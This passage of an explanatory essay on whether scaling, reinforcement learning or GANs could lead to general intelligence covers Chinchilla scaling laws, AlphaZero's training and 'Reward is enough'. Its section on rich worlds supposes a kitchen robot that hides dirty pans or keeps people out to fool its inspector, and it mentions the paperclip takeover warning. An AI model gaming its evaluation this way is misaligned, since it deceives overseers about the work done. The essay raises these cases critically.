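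Repairing the proof would require either a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, or some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers the suggestion that people can carry out any algorithm, including some whose results no learner could predict. But human working memory is small, so people carry out long algorithms with pen and paper, and the written steps would make learning easier if the data included them. If the data left them out, the task might be impossible for an uninteresting reason, just as nobody can learn to predict a message encrypted with a secret random key.

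A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. No method is best for every possible problem, but one whose bias suits a particular problem can do very well on it. Convolutional networks like AlexNet detect the same small patterns all over an image, which suits photographs. No one knows whether any network has a bias that suits all of human thinking.

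Guerzhoy's reply refutes the proof, but as Guerzhoy acknowledges, it doesn't show that gradient descent will succeed. The second premise therefore remains an empirical claim.

### Whether good prediction requires general abilities

A language model's loss on one token (a piece of text) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.61. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens.

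The third premise is that a low average loss requires real competence. A network can better predict the record of a chess game if it can tell which moves are legal and which are good, and it can better predict a worked solution in an algebra textbook if it can do algebra. The internet contains text on almost everything people write about, so anything a network fails to understand raises its loss, and gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce that loss.

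This is a good reason to expect prediction to produce many abilities, but it doesn't guarantee any particular one, because some abilities barely affect the average loss. Suppose that only one token in a million depends on a certain kind of reasoning, and that learning it raises the probability a network gives the right token from 1% to 99%. The loss on that token falls by about 4.6, but the average loss falls by less than 0.000005. A slight improvement in guessing where commas go would lower the average loss far more. A network may also find an easier way to lower the loss than the one its developers hope for. Sublime points out that it is hard to tell whether a model has reasoned its way to an answer or has seen enough similar text to produce it without reasoning.

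The relation between loss and ability is also irregular because some problems require every step to be right. If a problem takes 20 steps, a model with 80% accuracy per step solves about 1% of such problems. At 90% it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Someone who looked only at complete solutions would see an ability appear rather suddenly, although the accuracy of each step rose smoothly. Both Sublime and van Rooij and colleagues cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that many reported cases of "emergent" abilities in larger models came from the choice of measure.

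Schaeffer's finding helps predict the effects of scaling only if one knows which steps an ability consists of and how accurate the model will be at each. A smooth curve for the average loss doesn't provide this information, so it doesn't by itself predict which abilities will appear, or when.

Other abilities are not needed to predict text at all. One is storing long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored 0% in Hendrycks's profile. Pretraining never requires a model to retain anything it encounters after training, so it is hard to see why more pretraining would teach it to.

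### Whether data and computing power are enough

The best evidence for scaling is the regularity with which the loss falls. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data:

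$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

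Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Its size term is 406.4 divided by (70 billion)<sup>0.34</sup>, about 0.083, and its data term is 410.7 divided by (1.4 trillion)<sup>0.28</sup>, about 0.163. Adding these to the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94, which means that the model assigns the correct next token a geometric average probability of roughly 14%. At the floor, that probability would be about 18%.

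The table shows the same formula applied to Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and to two hypothetical models ten and a hundred times the size of Chinchilla, with proportionally more data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
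| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

*An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of training tokens has to double whenever the number of parameters doubles. Developers had been making networks larger while keeping the data at around 300 billion tokens. Gopher was four times larger than Chinchilla and took about the same amount of computation to train, but it had too little data for its size, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every task in the comparison. The paper's formula for loss implies that, with 300 billion tokens, even an infinitely large network would not have got below about 1.94, the loss it predicts for Chinchilla.

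The amount of computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so each of the last two rows needs a hundred times as much computation as the row above it. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.12 and the second by about 0.06. Whether the smaller reduction matters depends on how much it improves the model's abilities, which the formula does not predict. The predicted loss fell by only 0.06 between Gopher and Chinchilla, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, improved by more than 7%.

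The floor is less certain than the formula makes it look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published figure, refitted the formula and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. One of the lead researchers on the Chinchilla work confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the published values had also made the fit worse. The calculation for Chinchilla gives 1.92 with the original values before rounding and 1.97 with the new ones. The new result is 0.16 above the new floor, whereas the published formula puts the model 0.25 above the old one. If that distance is read as the amount left to learn, the two fits give quite different answers from the same experiments.

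*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) interprets the floor as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor. Even on this reading, the floor doesn't measure human-level intelligence, because people don't predict text perfectly. A model could match people at most tasks while its loss is well above the floor, or fall short of them even when its loss is very close to it.

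The new fit provides some evidence for the second premise. Most of the losses it predicts are very close to the actual ones. If gradient descent often got stuck in poor solutions, similar training runs would end with very different losses. Some larger models did end with losses up to 70% higher than models trained with similar amounts of computation. The five worst had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain their high losses. The close fit also shows only that gradient descent reliably reaches similar losses in similar runs. Another method might find much better weights for the same network.

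*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the Chinchilla fitting method "widely used", but a formula that fits past experiments can predict larger ones poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with more computation. The predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in computation grew. Developers can tolerate such errors when choosing a sensible ratio of data to parameters. Such errors are a bigger problem for anyone who extrapolates the curve over several hundredfold increases in computation to argue that scaling leads to AGI.

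The fourth premise also requires enough data to exist. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model in the table would need 140 trillion tokens, and much of what people know about the physical world isn't in text. Better data may reduce the amount needed. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study in which higher-quality data lowered the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

### A change of mind about scale

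Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had been one of the most influential believers in scaling. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He doubted another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He also thought that models generalise far worse than people and that pretraining data is finite.

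Sutskever doubted the third and fourth premises for pretraining as developers then practised it, but he wasn't saying that progress would stop or that deep learning had failed. He has an interest in being right, because he runs a company, Safe Superintelligence, that is betting on new research ideas. Companies that spend heavily on data centres likewise have an interest in the opposite view.

Benchmark scores have kept rising quickly since then. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this but argue that prominent benchmarks are unreliable because test questions leak into the training data, some tests are badly constructed, and developers optimise for the scores. These problems are real and reduce the weight that any single score deserves, but they do not show that nothing has improved.

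More basically, the rise is ambiguous evidence about scale because developers changed several things at once. They spent more on computation, added much more RL after pretraining, and let models work through a problem at length before answering. Better results from that combination show that some form of deep learning can go further than it had by 2025, but not that a larger network and more text would have been enough. Sutskever could regard the same results as what an age of research would be expected to produce.

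### Sublime's objections to the architecture

Sublime argues that all the systems he examines inherit limits from neural networks that make them unlikely to lead to AGI, and that more data or computing power would not remove these limits. He points to the networks' fixed inputs and outputs, their need for a differentiable objective, and the shrinking gains from self-training.

#### Fixed inputs and outputs

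A network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and Sublime says that changing them means retraining it from scratch. The early layers also restrict it, since layers suited to telling cats from dogs may not suit medical scans. AlphaStar, for example, could at first play only one of the three races in StarCraft II, and only on maps it had trained on, whereas even a weak human player can cope with a new map.

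AlphaStar's failure was real, but a fixed format doesn't imply a fixed range of tasks. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10<sup>47</sup> different ten-token messages, which can be poems, proofs or computer programs. It can also spell out unfamiliar words in smaller pieces. If developers connect the model to a search engine, a calculator or a robot, it can write a command, receive the result as text and decide what to do next, all through the same stream of tokens. This also undermines Sublime's claim that a network could never connect to systems it was not meant to reach, because whether it can depends on what the software around it permits.

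A new format doesn't require starting again either. In fine-tuning, developers keep the trained weights and continue training on new data, adding new layers where necessary. To adapt AlexNet from 1,000 categories of photograph to ten kinds of medical scan, they can replace its last layer, which has about 4 million of the 60 million weights, and keep the rest as a starting point. Sublime concedes that knowledge from an earlier architecture can be reused, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about starting from scratch.

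A narrower version of the objection still holds. Text is a slow and lossy way to control a body, and a model cannot add a new kind of input on its own. Most current systems also rely on developers to fine-tune the network because it does not adapt itself while it works. This last limitation concerns learning after training, though, and would remain even if the inputs were perfectly flexible.

#### The need for a differentiable objective

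Backpropagation needs a gradient for every layer and for the objective. Sublime argues that this excludes tasks where no one can write a suitable formula for the objective, such as rating a game move or an assistant's answer when the best one is unknown.

The policy-gradient identity removes most of this difficulty, because it requires the policy's probabilities to be differentiable but not the reward, which only has to be a number. AlphaGo Zero, one of Sublime's own examples, learned from the results of Go games, which are not differentiable. Developers of AI assistants can use human ratings in a similar way. However, the gradient estimates are noisy, so training takes many trials. Someone or something also has to supply a reward that reflects what people want, which is easy for Go but very hard for a good marriage or an original scientific question.

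Sublime adds that gradient descent may stop at a local minimum, where the error is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible. This can happen in theory, but the tight fit of the scaling laws suggests that it rarely ruins the training of large language models. He also argues that gradient-based learning cannot accommodate hard rules or symbolic structures. A network cannot easily guarantee that it will obey a rule, but it can write a program and have an ordinary interpreter execute it exactly. The combined system is arguably no longer pure deep learning, which is a fair objection to the claim that a network alone is enough. But this doesn't help Sublime much, since his paper is about the systems that people build.

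#### Gains that shrink to zero

Sublime's last argument is against the idea that AI systems could train one another in an intelligence explosion. He imagines all the problems in a field as a line. Training examples cover part of the line, and a system that generalises well can handle a longer part than it trained on. In self-training, that longer part becomes the training material for the next round. Sublime defines a gain function that is positive if the system generalises beyond its examples, zero if it handles only what it has already seen, and negative if it cannot handle even that. He argues that the gain goes to zero as the number of examples goes to infinity, so a fixed architecture must eventually stop improving.

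The mathematical argument fails as stated because Sublime also assumes that the gain never falls as the number of examples rises. A gain that never falls can't approach zero if it was ever above zero. Taken literally, his assumptions imply that no network ever generalises, which contradicts his own account of AlphaGo Zero. The argument needs a gain that first rises and then falls, which is plausible, but Sublime asserts the eventual decline without deriving it.

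Even if the decline is real, the conclusion doesn't follow, because shrinking gains can add up to any total. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach zero, but their sum grows without limit. Gains must also stop once a system has mastered everything in its field. The level the system has reached when progress ends is what matters, and in Go that level was well above the best human players.

Sublime has a better case if the network's size stays fixed, because under the Chinchilla formula a network with 70 billion parameters could not get below a loss of about 1.77 even with infinite data. Developers can respond with a larger network, and they can use the old one to produce training data for it, so the limit applies to one network and not to the method. The more serious obstacle to repeating AlphaGo Zero's success elsewhere is the lack of rules like Go's, which determine the winner of every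 game. When a model trains on its own essays or business plans, no comparable rules determine which ones are good, so more rounds of training could reinforce its mistakes.

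## Deep reinforcement learning: the argument that reward is enough

DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman play at Go without seeing any human games. It needed little more than the rules, which determine who wins. David Silver, who led that work, and three colleagues later argued that general intelligence could arise in the same way. In their view, a capable learner in a rich enough world needs only a simple reward to maximise, and it will develop the abilities that help it do so.

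### How AlphaZero learned to play

One of AlphaGo's networks learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through self-play, while another learned to predict the winner. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. AlphaZero also dropped methods that only suit Go, such as learning from each position in eight rotations and reflections, so the same program could learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

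AlphaZero has one network with two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each move, and the value estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the chess input as a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares, which show where each kind of piece stood in the last eight positions, along with details such as castling rights. The policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of illegal ones to zero. The weights start at random values, so the network's first outputs are meaningless.

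Training repeats the following steps:

1. From the current position, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. Each one favours moves that have a high probability under the policy, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. Some added noise ensures that unlikely moves get a chance.
2. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value. The search averages these estimates to rate the moves that led there.
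3. The program picks its move at random, in proportion to how many simulations went through each one.
4. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its policy is closer to the search's preferences and its value is closer to the actual result. The next games use the new weights.

The loss for one position is:

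$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, **p** is the list of the network's move probabilities, and **π** is the list of proportions from the search. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network assigns them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. In 800 simulations, the search tries them 200, 560 and 40 times, or 25%, 70% and 5% of the time. Looking ahead shows that the second move is better than it seemed. The policy term of the loss is 1.09, and it falls to its minimum of 0.75 if the network learns to produce the search's percentages without searching. If the network values the position at 0.2 and the player goes on to lose, which counts as −1, the value term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44.

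The policy is therefore trained by supervised learning, with targets that the program generates itself. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead, and training the network to imitate the search improves the next search. The results of finished games keep this process from being circular. Near the end of a game, even a short search reaches positions that the rules can score, so the network can learn accurate values there first. Those values then help the search judge earlier positions.

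### What it achieved without human games

Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results in *Science* in December 2018. Their paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, compared AlphaZero with champion programs for chess (Stockfish) and shogi (Elmo), and with AlphaGo Zero.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | First overtook | Result after training |
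|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days | the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 30 hours | won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

Other accounts often give different figures for Go because DeepMind published two sets. The 2017 paper reports 21 million games in 34 hours, and the 2018 paper reports 140 million games in 13 days. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, asked whether the change was a misprint. A new, longer training run is more likely, since the time AlphaZero needed to overtake AlphaGo also changed, from 8 hours to 30.

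These times are short only because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, and AlphaZero played more than 750 times that many games of Go in training. During play, however, it searched far fewer positions than Stockfish. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

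AlphaZero is the strongest example of RL reaching great skill without human data. During training it rediscovered the twelve most popular human chess openings. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that the program also learned to protect its king and arrange its pawns in familiar ways, although its only reward was for the result of the game. It played in an unfamiliar style too, often sacrificing pieces early for a long-term advantage.

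*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that general and strong play are compatible. Only the training method is general, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go. AlphaZero was also given the complete rules of each game, which it used to work out the consequences of every move in its search. Silver later worked on systems that mastered such games without being given the rules in advance, according to Folha de Pernambuco's 2026 profile *Quem é David Silver*. Such systems still need the game itself to practise on.

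### From board games to general intelligence

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the general argument in *Reward is enough*. They imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, learn how tides move them, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and eventually run a company. The agent would acquire these abilities, none of which is rewarded directly, because they bring in more pebbles.

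The argument assumes that the natural world is so complex that success at almost any goal requires many abilities. If so, the reward can be simple, and its exact choice matters little. It also assumes that an agent can learn those abilities by trial and error. Silver and his co-authors keep this second assumption separate from their hypothesis, which is that intelligence can be understood as a means of maximising reward, whatever the kind of agent. They only conjecture that powerful RL agents in complex environments will become generally intelligent in practice.

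TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), a critique of the paper, calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says its defenders repeat it instead of giving evidence. The hypothesis does risk being empty, because any behaviour maximises some reward, since one can always define a reward for exactly that behaviour. But Silver and colleagues recognise this and make the stronger claim that intelligence would arise from many rewards that nobody chose for that purpose. One can test this claim by fixing the reward first and then seeing which abilities appear. AlphaZero passes such a test for the abilities that Go requires.

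### What a rich world demands

To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead rivals who are watching. Silver and his co-authors conclude that maximising reward in such a world requires all these abilities. Their second example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which might need language to foresee a mess and social skill to persuade children to make less of one.

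The conclusion follows only if there is no easier way to get the reward. In the paper's example, a person might judge the kitchen by inspecting it occasionally. A robot could then do well by hiding the dirty pans before each visit, or by keeping everyone out of the kitchen. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that such surprises are common even in very simple systems. An agent may also earn a lot of reward without many of the abilities it would need to behave perfectly, just as a language model can have a low average loss without learning a rare kind of reasoning.

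Squirrels are a problem for the argument because they have lived in the same natural world as people, with much the same needs, without developing abilities such as algebra. Silver and his co-authors could reply that a squirrel's brain is too small, since they assume that every agent has limited capacity. They also expect different rewards and environments to lead to different kinds of intelligence. But if a rich world produces squirrels as readily as people, most of the explanation for general intelligence has to come from the agent, which the hypothesis does not specify.

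### One number for many goals

Vamplew and his co-authors accept that an agent should maximise something, but deny that a single number is enough to represent reward. They would give the agent a list of rewards, one for each objective. For example, an animal has to balance food, water, pain and company, and a self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy and the risk of harm. Silver and his co-authors had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of several objectives.

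A weighted combination can miss sensible compromises. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. If speed and safety count equally, the first two routes each score 5 and the third scores 4. If one counts for more, the route that is best at it scores even higher, while the third still scores 4. No weighting makes the robot choose the third route, though many people would choose it.

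This shows that weighted averages are too limited, but it doesn't rule out using a single number as the reward. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would be 0, 0 and 4 for the three routes, and the robot would choose the third. This reward is harder to use when the scores build up over time, because the lower of two daily totals is not the sum of rewards for each minute. The robot would have to keep track of both totals or wait until the evening for its reward.

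Some preferences can't be expressed by one number. Vamplew and his co-authors mention lexicographic preferences, in which any improvement in one objective outweighs any improvement in another. Suppose a robot loses a million points for an accident, earns one for arriving on time, and maximises its expected total. It will accept a one in two million risk of an accident in order to be punctual. A larger penalty would only lower the risk it accepts, whereas a robot that always put safety first would accept no added risk. This is a limit in principle, but people don't always put safety first either, since they accept a small risk of an accident when they drive to the cinema.

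A further, more practical argument is that an agent that records food and water separately can change its behaviour as soon as it becomes thirsty, whereas one that has only seen a combined score can't tell which part came from water. However, an RL agent also observes its surroundings, and it could learn to predict how its actions affect food and water even if its reward combined them. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with a single reward could develop such internal signals, but they think that designing them in is easier and would let people inspect and correct the trade-offs. These are good reasons to build agents with several rewards, but they don't show that one reward is insufficient.

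Their paper also objects that the pebble collector closely resembles the superintelligent machine in a famous AI safety warning, which is told to make paperclips and ends up enslaving humanity and using up all available resources. If one simple reward could produce general intelligence, the result might be very dangerous. This is an objection to building such an agent and gives no reason to think it would be unintelligent.

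### Goals that a reward cannot express

Mathematicians have studied a related claim, the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) is about this hypothesis. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that Markov rewards, which depend only on the present state and action, can't express some tasks.

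A small example shows why. A car drives round a circuit with two stretches of road, and its owner wants it to keep to the same side on both, whether left or right. The reward depends only on the stretch and the side, so it consists of four numbers. Together, the policies "always left" and "always right" collect each number once per lap, as do the two policies that change sides. The two pairs therefore earn the same total, so the consistent policies can't both earn more than each of the inconsistent ones.

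The difficulty disappears if the car's state includes the side it used on the previous stretch, because the reward can then be 1 when the car stays on that side and 0 otherwise. Using several rewards also helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a list of Markov rewards can pick out any set of acceptable deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the finite problems it considers, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a single reward can express a task and construct that reward if it can.

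These theorems matter to anyone who has to turn a wish into a reward, but they do little to weaken the claim that reward is enough for intelligence. Silver and his co-authors allow what the agent receives from its environment to depend on the whole history, so the car's owner could have the reward she wants. They also note that the reward hypothesis is a different claim from their own. Their argument requires only that some rewards take general intelligence to pursue, and a reward for collecting pebbles would be sufficient, even if no reward could express what makes a good marriage.

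### Whether an agent could learn it

The argument is weakest where it moves from what the best possible agent would do to what a real agent can learn. Silver and his co-authors do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

The argument might fail where rewards are rare. If a door opens only after 20 correct choices in a row between left and right, an agent that chooses at random will open it about once in a million attempts. With 40 choices, it will succeed about once in a trillion. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself, so that a loss for one side was a win for the other, but an agent trying to prove a theorem or cure a disease has no such opponent.

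Silver and his co-authors answer that an agent can learn from more than the reward. It can learn to predict what it will observe next, use those predictions to plan, and watch how others behave. It can also use a value function to estimate whether it is getting closer to a distant reward. These methods reduce the number of trials an agent needs, but nobody has shown that they reduce it enough for an agent that starts with no knowledge in the natural world.

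Speed is a second problem. AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess in 9 hours because a computer can simulate a chessboard perfectly and much faster than people can play. If each trial in a real kitchen took an hour, one robot working day and night would need about 5,000 years to complete 44 million trials, and a thousand robots would need five. Unlike lost games of chess, mistakes in a real kitchen also break things.

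An agent could learn faster in a simulated kitchen than in a real one, but someone has to build the simulation. If it leaves out how wet glass slips or how a tired person talks, the agent never needs to learn about them. AlphaZero's success depended on a world simple enough to simulate, but the argument that reward is enough relies on the richness of the natural world. An agent that could learn from far fewer trials, or a simulator learned from data, might solve this problem. AlphaZero provides no evidence that either is possible, because it had a perfect simulator and practically unlimited practice.

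### How far evolution supports the argument

Evolution is the best precedent for the claim. Natural selection has no foresight and a simple criterion, reproductive success, yet it produced human beings. Silver and his co-authors treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal and suggest that learning from rewards inside the brain explains how a baby's abilities develop into an adult's.

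Natural selection shows that a process that optimises for one thing in a rich world can lead to general intelligence. It also weakens the argument that a reward must be carefully designed, since nobody designed the one that natural selection optimises. But it took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, and most lineages under the same pressure never produced anything like human intelligence. It is therefore poor evidence about how soon or how reliably an artificial version would work.

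The analogy also mixes two kinds of learning. Evolution selects among organisms, while an RL agent learns during its own lifetime. Vamplew and his co-authors stress that no animal gets a reward for reproductive success as such. An animal feels hunger, thirst, pain and attachment, which evolved because they tended to help its ancestors reproduce. These drives don't seem to have fixed relative values either, because food is worth more to a hungry animal. The brain chemical dopamine mostly signals that a reward was better than expected, and it does so for many different goals, which makes it a poor candidate for the brain's single reward.

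A newborn animal starts with drives, senses and ways of learning that evolution has already tuned. Evolution is therefore a precedent for searching over whole agents, including their rewards, and a weaker precedent for training a single agent that starts with random weights and one fixed reward. Developers could imitate evolution by also searching over reward signals and learning algorithms, but they would then need to run many lifetimes of learning instead of one.

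### A superhuman program with a serious weakness

If abilities arise because the environment requires them, an agent may lack abilities that its training never required. KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, had such a gap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat it. Such an opponent, called an adversarial policy, only needs to find moves to which its victim responds badly, and doesn't have to be good at the game in general.

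The adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help.

Self-play explains how such a weakness can survive. A program that practises against itself sees mainly positions that its own style of play produces. If neither side ever tries a certain strange plan, the program never loses to it, and can become almost unbeatable in ordinary games without learning how to answer it. This is consistent with the hypothesis of Silver and his co-authors, who expect only the abilities that an environment repeatedly requires. But it means that a superhuman win rate is weak evidence of general understanding, even of Go.

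The obvious remedy is to train the program against the attack, so that earning reward requires the missing ability. Wang and colleagues found that the core vulnerability persisted in versions of KataGo that had undergone such training. This is stronger evidence against the argument, because the training required the ability and clearly rewarded it. More RL might still fix the problem, but Go has fixed rules and a small board. An agent in the natural world would face far more kinds of unusual situation, with fewer chances to practise each one.

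### The era of experience

Silver and Richard Sutton, who wrote *Reward is enough* with two others, gave the argument its current form in an April 2025 paper on the "Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. They expect this experience to eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems. The agents would use world models to predict the effects of their actions, and they would keep adapting for months or years instead of no longer learning after training.

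Much of this continues the earlier paper, which argued that an agent can't learn from existing data how to do something that nobody in the data has done. For example, records of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Silver has since compared human data to a fossil fuel, a shortcut that will run out, and self-taught systems to a renewable source. AlphaZero supports part of this comparison, since it surpassed human players without using their games. But the comparison also depends on the same thing happening in science or engineering, where a rule that scores the result is harder to find.

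Silver left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence, registered in November 2025. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes its aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on what people already know. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker* reports that he hopes to find a law that would explain all intelligence and help to build it, a breakthrough he has compared to Darwin's. It also puts the company's funding at 1.1 billion dollars and its valuation at 5.1 billion, with Nvidia, Google and a British state fund among the investors.

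In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply the Nvidia processors for its "superlearners", according to Adshead (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it had hired six people from DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and a venture capital firm. They received the title of cofounder, though none had founded the company, as Constantin (2026) observed in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*.

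Folha de Pernambuco describes the company as working in secret, and press coverage up to September 2026 dealt with its money, computers and staff rather than experiments. The funding shows that investors take Silver's record seriously, but not whether an agent that starts without human knowledge will learn anything useful outside a game or a simulator. A convincing result would be a system that learned a broad set of practical skills from its own experience, without a perfect simulator or a separate reward for each skill.

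## Generative adversarial networks: how they work and why they lost ground

AlphaZero's reward came from the rules of Go, but no rule determines whether a picture looks like a real photograph. In a GAN, a second network learns to score the pictures that the first one generates, and it keeps learning as they improve. GANs led image generation until about 2021, when diffusion models overtook them. Researchers have since used adversarial training to make diffusion models faster.

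### The objective

Goodfellow and colleagues express the contest between the two networks in one formula:

$$\min_G\max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here p is the distribution of the real data, z is the random input, G(z) is the sample that the generator makes from z, and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a high probability, and the second is high when it gives generated samples a low one. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it, which the generator can do only through the second term.

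For any fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple form. Let q(x) be the probability that the generator produces x. Each x then contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to the total. The slope of this with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

If the generator matches the data exactly, p equals q and the best discriminator gives every sample a probability of ½. The value is then log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that no generator can get a lower value against the best discriminator, because the value is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p and q, a measure of difference that is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

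Suppose the real data are half cats and half dogs, the generator produces 90% cats and 10% dogs, and nothing else about the pictures matters. The best discriminator gives a cat a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357 of being real, and a dog 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833. The value is

0.5 log 0.357 + 0.5 log 0.833 + 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167 ≈ −1.18,

which is above the equilibrium value of −1.39. Each cat adds log 0.643 = −0.44 to the generator's term and each dog adds log 0.167 = −1.79. The generator can therefore lower the value by producing fewer cats and more dogs, so the gradient pushes it towards the outcome it has neglected.

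In practice, the formula gives the generator a weak signal early in training, when its samples are so bad that the discriminator gives them almost no probability of being real. If D is 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score, before it is converted to a probability, is only 0.01 in size. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point and keeps the same equilibrium.

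"Generative Adversarial Nets" also proves that the generator's distribution q converges to the real distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and each update changes q directly. In practice, training changes the generator's network weights rather than q itself, and in the paper's experiments the discriminator took only one step for each generator step. The proof doesn't cover this case, and training often goes wrong in one of two ways.

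### Mode collapse

In mode collapse, the generator turns many different random inputs into the same or nearly the same output. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* calls complete collapse rare and partial collapse common. In partial collapse, the generator might keep producing the same colours and textures, or different views of one dog.

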